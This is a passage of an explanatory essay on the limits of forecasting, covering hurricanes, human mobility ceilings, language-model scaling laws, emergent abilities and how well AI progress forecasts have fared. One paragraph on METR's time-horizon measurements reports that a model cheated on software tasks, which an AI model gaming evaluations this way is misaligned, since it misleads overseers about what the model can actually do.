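Better inputs seem to be the main reason three of the seven limits moved. Hurricane forecasts improved because they started from smaller errors. Forecasts of inflation and economic growth beat simple baselines mostly over short periods or by estimating current conditions well. Better models mattered more for the North Atlantic Oscillation and measles, and the measles models used birth records that had existed all along. Learning from data moved the limits for El Niño and for forecasting from past weather. This division is rough because most cases involved more than one kind of improvement.

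Changing the target accounts for all four "replaced" verdicts. *Prediction* (2010) illustrates why this can work so well with the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet physicists can calculate the pressure of the air very accurately. Yan and Rahal point out that asking whether somebody will have a child, instead of when, also changes how much of the outcome is due to chance. Landsea and Cangialosi recommended this type of change for hurricanes, with more emphasis on reliable probabilities of wind and flooding, which would be useful whether or not track forecasts had reached their limit.

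Yan and Rahal go further and argue that nobody can know where the limit of prediction lies. After every improvement, some error remains, and researchers can't tell how much of it is chance and how much comes from something they haven't measured. They conclude that people should speak only tentatively about how predictable things are with current data and technology. This is a good reason to treat the limits that stood as provisional, but not to expect improvement, because the reducible part of the error is unknown and could be tiny. Forty-three years of failure to forecast exchange rates is still evidence that next year's attempts will fail too.

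### A ceiling on predicting where people go

An example from another field, the study of human movement, shows how a calculated limit can fail. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues used three months of phone records from 50,000 people to calculate that no method could predict a typical person's location more than 93% of the time.

They first estimated the entropy S of each person's movements, which is the uncertainty about the next location given all the earlier ones. They then used Fano's inequality, a theorem that links entropy to the lowest possible rate of error. As *An entropy-based approach to the study of human mobility and behavior* sets out, the ceiling Π for a person who visits N places is the solution of

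S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where the base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. For someone with 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, the ceiling is 93%. If the entropy were twice as high, the ceiling would be 84%.

Song and colleagues estimated the entropy with a method from data compression. For each point in a person's record, they found the length of the shortest sequence starting there that had not appeared earlier. The entropy is roughly log₂ n divided by the average of these lengths, where n is the length of the record. People with regular habits repeat long sequences, so their estimated entropy is low. A record of 1,000 hours with an average sequence length of 13 gives about 0.77 bits.

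Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, calculated ceilings in the same way for three sets of location data, mostly from GPS. They then tried to predict the next place each person would visit. Their methods included a simple model that used only the last two places and neural networks that could use a much longer history.

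| Data | Calculated ceiling | Simple model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, 100 people, 15 months | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva, 185 people, 24 months | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing, 182 people, 36 months | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Fano's inequality is a theorem, so no method using the same information should beat a correctly calculated ceiling by such margins. The entropy estimates were most likely too high. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (2019), the same researchers argue that the compression method misses patterns linking visits far apart in the record. They found that one location remained informative about much later ones, whereas in a short-memory process that information would disappear quickly. A second compression method also gave lower entropies for the same data, which implies higher ceilings.

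Kulkarni and colleagues showed that the method was unreliable, but they did not retest the 93% figure on Song's phone data, so they did not show that it was too low. The figure is also for an easy task, predicting where someone will be each hour. Someone who goes to work and back moves twice a day, so a forecast of "same place as an hour ago" is right for 22 hours out of 24, or 92% of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) found that the ceiling for predicting the next *different* place was only about 71%. Others lowered the ceiling for the original task to 81–85% by accounting for which places a person could reach in time, according to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016).

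All these ceilings apply only to forecasts based on a person's past locations. Even if a ceiling is correct, a forecaster who could also see the person's calendar might exceed it. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes much of the remaining error in forecasts based on past locations to visits to new places.

### The case that most things are unpredictable

The count could give too optimistic an impression if most of what people want to forecast cannot be predicted. Makridakis and Taleb (2009) argued in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that practically all the complex systems that affect our lives are hard to predict. They also made the stronger claim that nobody can reliably assess how uncertain the forecasts are.

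Spyros Makridakis ran competitions that compared forecasting methods on thousands of series, mostly from business and economics. Across 4,004 series, repeating the latest value gave an average error of 17.9%. One of the best methods, which extends the recent trend but gradually flattens it, had an error of 13.6%. Adjusting for the seasons alone accounted for almost half of that improvement. A more sophisticated statistical method did slightly worse, at 14.2%.

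Makridakis and Taleb used the Dow Jones share index from 1900 to 2007 to support the claim about uncertainty. The index moved by more than four standard deviations on 184 days, compared with about two expected if its changes had followed a bell curve. Its volatility also differed so much between decades that one decade was a poor guide to the next. They concluded that people should plan for large surprises instead of relying on forecasts.

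Later competitions, also organized by Makridakis, support part of this view. In the M6 competition of 2022–23, teams forecast which of 100 shares and funds would do best, and about three-quarters of the teams did worse than a forecast that gave every asset the same chances. Sales were easier to predict. In the M5 competition of 2020, the winning forecasts of Walmart sales had about 22% less error than the best simple benchmark, although fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

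The 2018 M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, produced the best evidence against the stronger claim. The winning method had nearly 10% less error than the benchmark. The 95% intervals from the top two methods contained about 95% and 96% of the outcomes, so forecasters can assess ordinary uncertainty quite well.

Makridakis and Taleb were also too pessimistic about weather and climate. They wrote that meteorologists could improve on a forecast of "same as today" for up to three days, but at the time weather forecasts were already useful for more than a week. Makridakis and Bakas later put the limit at around ten days and praised meteorologists for judging their own uncertainty well. On global warming, Makridakis and Taleb wrote that "accurate predictions are not possible and uncertainty cannot be reduced". Another article in the same journal issue proposed forecasting no change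 in temperature, and the world has since warmed by about half a degree. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later warming, and 14 did after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences.

Makridakis and Taleb's warning still matters for outcomes outside a 95% interval. An interval can have the right coverage without indicating how large the misses will be. In a financial crisis, many forecasts miss in the same direction at once, and an average over 100,000 mostly unrelated series would barely show this.

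## Can an AI model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

Developers can predict a language model's average error on text before they train it, often to within 1%. They can also predict its scores on some tests, though less accurately, and many tests have no reliable trend to extend. Two papers in 2022 claimed there were limits on predicting a model's specific abilities in advance. Researchers have since partly overcome those limits, mostly when predicting results that were already known.

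### What a scaling law predicts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the logarithmic penalty from the coin example, averaged over the tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more data with more computing. A basic formula, as given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

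L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing used in training, and researchers estimate the other three numbers from small models. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, partly because nobody can always guess the next word of a text.

Suppose three small models, trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, have losses of 3.70, 3.10 and 2.68 nats. The first tenfold increase in computing cut the loss by 0.60 and the second by 0.42, which is 70% as much. If the pattern continues, the next three tenfold increases will cut it by 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14, and a model trained with 10²³ operations should have a loss of about 2.04. A forecast that this model would have the same loss as the largest of the three would then be 32% too high.

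Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the middle model's loss had come out as 3.12, the forecast would be 1.90 instead of 2.04. Researchers therefore fit the curve to many models, and the results have been good even for forecasts made before the large model was trained. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the loss of GPT-4 from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. Marin, an open research project, published a forecast for the largest of its Delphi models, which took 10²³ operations to train. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less computing than the training run and was within 0.2% of the final loss. *Skaling* (2026) tested a new formula retrospectively on 112 expensive training runs and found an average error of 0.6%, compared with about 2.3% for the usual formula.

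Small models help predict how larger ones will perform only if researchers tune them carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When they tried four or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable curve. With 64, the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of larger models.

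A scaling law also assumes the training recipe stays the same, and a smooth curve doesn't prove the recipe is good. Kaplan's group concluded that developers should enlarge their models much faster than their training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained many large models on too little text.

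### Two declarations in 2022

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it will be able to write a program or solve an equation. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that loss was predictable but that "specific model capabilities, inputs, and outputs can't be predicted ahead of time". They worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and several of them had helped to discover the scaling laws.

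Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. They compared predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. They also pointed out that people can give a language model any kind of input, so its developers may not know most of what it can do even after training it.

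Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples and wrote that such abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". One of these abilities was judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single solved example, and its creators suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's model PaLM, which had a similar design but was trained with about eight times as much computing, later did better than guessing.

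Wei and colleagues' limit is narrower than Ganguli and colleagues' because it rules out only predictions made by extending the trend in the same score. Wei and colleagues also looked for a better method and found that, on six tasks, the probability small models gave to the right answer was improving even while their scores looked random. But this did not let them predict how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

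### How a scoring rule can make progress look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the model's accuracy is

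accuracy = pⁿ

A model with 50% per-token accuracy has a 0.1% chance of getting every token of a ten-token answer right. At 80% the chance is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. As per-token accuracy improves steadily, the model's score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 200 questions, a model with 50% per-token accuracy would most likely get none right and appear to lack the ability.

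Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict rule but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top choice among several options is correct.

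They acknowledged that errors are not independent. For example, a model that gets all ten tokens right half the time and all ten wrong the other half has a per-token accuracy of 50%. It gets the whole answer right 50% of the time, rather than the 0.1% expected if errors were independent.

### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

A smooth trend in per-token accuracy can still give a poor forecast of how often whole answers are right. If researchers predict 95% accuracy per token and the true figure is 93% or 97%, a ten-token answer will be entirely correct 48% or 74% of the time instead of 60%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that people usually care about the stricter, whole-answer score. It also warns of hindsight bias, since researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen that score jump.

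Multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because the score depends on the wrong options too. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, but raise that of a tempting wrong one from 1% to 5%. It would then get the question wrong even though the right option had become more likely. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured the effect on a test of school science. The probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with the amount of computing used in training for about 90% of the questions. When they measured it as a share of the probability given to the listed options, the correlation was strong for only about 40%. The Brier score, a smooth measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, did not solve the problem.

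Some jumps also remain under smooth measures such as the Brier score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two large multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, one in English and one in Chinese. The Brier score on both tests began to improve only after a model's loss fell below a certain level.

Chance can also play a part. Training starts from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in these numbers tended either to master a task or to fail it, even under a smooth measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied five sizes of model, with ten random starts each. Abilities appeared suddenly during training, when a model learned which earlier tokens mattered for the task. Larger models were more likely to succeed, so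 the chance of success may be predictable even if the result of a single run is not. Developers can record the random numbers before they start, so the result isn't pure chance, but nobody knows how to tell what a given set will lead to without running the training.

### Forecasts of test scores

For many tests, researchers have no clear trend to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, jumped, rose before falling again, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small changes in a study's design could also change the trend. One test of common sense had an irregular trend in the earlier study but a smooth one in another study, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

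These results describe ordinary practice, which better methods might improve. Some of the irregularity was an artefact. A test that appeared to have no trend in one study had a clearer trend in another that covered a wider range of losses. Averages over dozens of tests have clearer trends than single tests, much as seasonal averages do in Ganguli and colleagues' comparison.

OpenAI made one of the first prospective forecasts of a test score. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, where a sudden new ability would have been most visible.

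Another approach uses models that other people have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) combined the test scores of about 100 public models. The method summarizes each model by a few general abilities, and assumes that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from weaker models. Simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. But the method can't predict performance on a new kind of task unless many models already have scores on it.

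Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability that small models don't yet show. They gave the models extra training on examples of the task, known as fine-tuning. This let weaker models succeed, and more examples lowered the threshold further. If D is the number of examples, the loss at which scores begin to rise is roughly

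E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

Snell and colleagues fitted this curve and extended it back to the few examples that people normally include in a question. On four tests, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats. Even an error that small can correspond to a large difference in computing. In the earlier example, the last 0.1 nats before 10²³ operations required about five times as much computing. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much computing. The computing used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so the method gave at most about a year's notice.

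Several forecasts published in 2026 had smaller errors, but some solved an easier problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks, with an average error of about 2%, versus more than 3% for fitted S-shaped curves. However, the network uses a model's earlier scores, so it predicts how training will continue, not how a model will do before training starts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) closely predicted the loss and average test score of a model trained with eight times as much computing as any in the fit.

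### Forecasting from hints

The best recent results on difficult tests come from giving small models part of the answer. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy rose as they revealed more. In simplified form, their law is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is now the base-10 logarithm of the computing and H is the share of the solution that the model sees. The full version also has a floor and a ceiling.

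Suppose that β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is −36. Without hints, models trained with 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations score 0.06% and 0.25%, which are hard to tell apart on a test of normal length. With the whole solution except the final answer, they score 18% and 50%, a difference large enough to measure how much computing helps. In this example, a full hint raises the score as much as a 10,000-fold increase in computing, so a model trained with 10²³ operations should score 18% without any hints.

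Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Marin's Delphi models with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within three percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across five families of models and three tests, including competition mathematics and expert-level questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the ordinary law predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast from hints was off by three points.

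The Delphi forecast used a different kind of hint because the smallest models made little use of written solutions. A stronger model that was given the solution helped choose each token. At moderate and high hint levels, accuracy was higher when van Adrichem and colleagues left the small model out, so those scores partly reflect the stronger model. They also needed several copies of each small model with different random starts. The average error over nine forecasts was 10.2 points with one copy of each model, compared with 3.3 with several.

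All of these forecasts are hindcasts, made after the large models already existed. The main results leave out cases where no model in a family ever solved the problem, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also requires worked solutions, so it can't be used on problems that people have not yet solved.

### Reasoning training and computing at the time of use

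Most scaling laws describe a model's initial training on text, but since late 2024 developers have greatly improved models after that stage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. The initial training was the same for all three scores, so a law based only on that training would have predicted one score, not three.

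Repeated attempts can matter even more when somebody can check the answers. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Its ability therefore depends partly on how much the user is willing to spend on attempts.

Researchers have begun to forecast the effects of this later training. In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of long reinforcement learning runs and predicted fairly well how the runs would continue. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested whether models fresh from their initial training could tell good answers from subtly flawed ones. The results had a correlation of more than 90% with the models' performance after further training, which standard tests often predicted poorly. However, this method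 requires a model that has already been through initial training, the most expensive stage.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses thousands of test results to estimate a different quantity, the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This range can account for differences in how well developers use current methods, but not for methods that nobody has invented yet. A lab with perfectly fitted scaling laws in 2023 would still have missed much of the gain from reasoning methods. Popper's argument about future knowledge applies here, because developers can't include a discovery in a forecast before they make it.

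### The verdicts

The limit Wei and colleagues described still holds as they worded it. When small models score near zero, simply extending the trend in their scores gives poor forecasts, as the 13-point error on GSM8K shows.

Ganguli and colleagues' broader claim needs more than one verdict. For named tests and a fixed training recipe, the limit "moved" within four years. OpenAI forecast HumanEval performance in advance, but for the easier problems, while the evidence for abilities that small models barely show comes from hindcasts. These successes cover a limited set of tests, and Lourie and colleagues' count suggests that ordinary methods fail on most tasks. Where an ability depends on the random start of training, the right verdict may become "replaced", because researchers can estimate the chance that a model will acquire the ability but not whether a particular model will.

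Part of the limit remains, because nobody has found a way to list in advance the abilities that people have not thought to test. All the forecasting methods start from a known task, and most need scored examples of it.

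## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most scored forecasts of AI progress predicted slower progress than occurred, especially those made in 2021 and 2022 and those about mathematics. Forecasts of test scores a year ahead have since become fairly accurate. A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. For example, measured progress in 2025 was about two-thirds as fast as one well-known scenario predicted.

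### Two kinds of error

Suppose that two people forecast test scores and always miss by 20 percentage points. The first is too low every time and could remove the whole error by adding 20 points to each forecast. The second is too low half the time and too high the other half, so no such correction would help. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with the formula

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

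Both people have an average squared error of 400, which comes entirely from the average error for the first person and entirely from the variance for the second.

Forecast errors that mostly fall in the same direction suggest a poor method. Real unpredictability would produce wide errors centred on zero, although ignorance can produce them too. Forecasts from several years are needed to tell which kind of error forecasters are making, because errors from the same year aren't independent. One invention, such as training models to reason, can raise scores on many tests at once, so ten forecasts may all be too low for the same reason.

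### The first tournaments

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, but the score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), notes that these results lay in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. Results on the other two tests, which used images and video, were closer to the forecasts, and one was slightly lower than forecast.

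The forecasting website may have made the ranges too narrow. One of the forecasters, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, complained that the site limited how much uncertainty people could enter. The forecaster thought that a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile.

Steinhardt, who had also underestimated progress, registered new forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. Both results fell near the middle of the new ranges. Two results forecast only one year ahead are weak evidence, but they suggest that forecasters could correct part of the error once they had noticed it.

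The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and some were superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well overall.

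Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, in 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their underestimates of AI.

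### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of people who publish AI research, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined estimate from 352 researchers was a 50% chance by 2061. In 2022, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the combined estimate from 2,778 researchers moved that date to 2047.

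Nobody can score those dates yet, but there are reasons to distrust them. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, 20 years before their 50% date of 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines could do every *occupation*, the combined answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 2047 and 2116 dates should be close together. They are 69 years apart, a far larger gap than the 13-year revision that attracted attention.

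The surveys also asked about narrower milestones. Some of those forecasts can now be checked, and they include errors in both directions. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast was that AI would match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, by about 2050. AI did so about 25 years earlier. But the researchers also expected a machine to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, and a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and neither happened on time.

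### Forecasts one year ahead

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Target | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
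|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
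| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasts were still more accurate than predicting no change from those higher scores. On the four tests scored in percentages, they missed by an average of 10 points, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 30.

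The forecasts for those tests showed only a mild tendency to underestimate the results. Three results were above the forecast, one of them by less than a point, and one was below. The average error accounts for about 28% of the squared error by the formula above, but four tests are too few to estimate that share reliably. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

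Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that with a better starting figure, the usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have given a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Public concern grew much less than people expected.

### METR's time horizon

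The most widely used trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and paid skilled people to attempt them, to find out how long each one takes a person. It then fits a curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is

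chance = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, and h is the model's time horizon. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks but only 9% of 20-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. It is not the time the model spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also noted that since 2024 it might have been doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026). To extrapolate either trend, a forecaster calculates

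horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about 56 minutes. For November 2026, 21 months later, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.5 hours |
| 5 months | 17 hours |
| 4 months | 36 hours |
| 3 months | 119 hours |

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend's forecast was too low by a factor of five. The faster trend's forecasts included 40 hours, but they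 ranged from 17 to 119.

Forecasters kept relying on the slower trend well into 2026. That spring the newsletter Understanding AI extrapolated a doubling every six or seven months and expected week-long tasks in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, made predictions in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours and the slower trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the January forecasts for software "already feel much too conservative".

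Expert panels made the same mistake. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026 it asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If task length doubled every 3.6 months from May, AI would reach eight hours by October 2026.

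### How good is the measurement?

Some of the apparent error in these forecasts may come from how progress is measured. When METR (2026) replaced part of its task collection in January, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and it estimated how long the others would take.

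The problem gets worse for stronger models. Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, so METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. The model's horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that difference equals about 17 months of progress. The November measurements used longer tasks.

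The growth rate seems more reliable than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time people take, so the trend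 since early 2025 is a better basis for extrapolation than the whole trend since 2019.

A bigger doubt is whether the horizon describes ordinary work, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's implied horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, because some of the tasks that staff gave the models may have been impossible. But METR's November tests also found weaknesses in judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue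 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Two surprises in 2026

Forecasters expected AI to progress much more slowly in research mathematics than it did. In 2016 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal until about 2060. In the 2023 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was around 2050. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the end of July Cotra thought the prediction had probably failed, though Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) calls the case more ambiguous than it first seemed. In October OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 problems, and in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

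Yet the 2025 survey had forecast FrontierMath almost exactly. Its forecasters started from a recent score and looked only one year ahead. The researchers in Grace's surveys had no trend to extrapolate and had to judge how far a distant milestone lay beyond what AI could then do. Their failure therefore reflects the difficulty of forecasting distant milestones more than anything particular to mathematics, though their errors were always in the same direction.

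The second surprise came from the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design and architecture, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The index had no history to extrapolate, and the 2025 survey had closed before it existed. A forecaster could still have looked at how fast scores rose on other tests. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when each score s is converted to log-odds:

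log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

During 2025, the log-odds of benchmark scores rose by 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 2.1 on Cybench, 2.1 on OSWorld and 3.5 on FrontierMath. A year of improvement at these rates would have raised a Remote Labor Index score of 2.5% (log-odds of −3.66) to 8%, 18%, 17% or 46%, respectively.

The actual score was near the top of that range, and the two other leading models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21%, near the middle. This hindcast is generous, since some of the 2025 results came after October. It suggests that the rise was larger than a typical forecast would have predicted, but still plausible given earlier tests. The range, from 8% to 46%, is also so wide that an employer could hardly have planned around it.

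### Forecasts that were too fast

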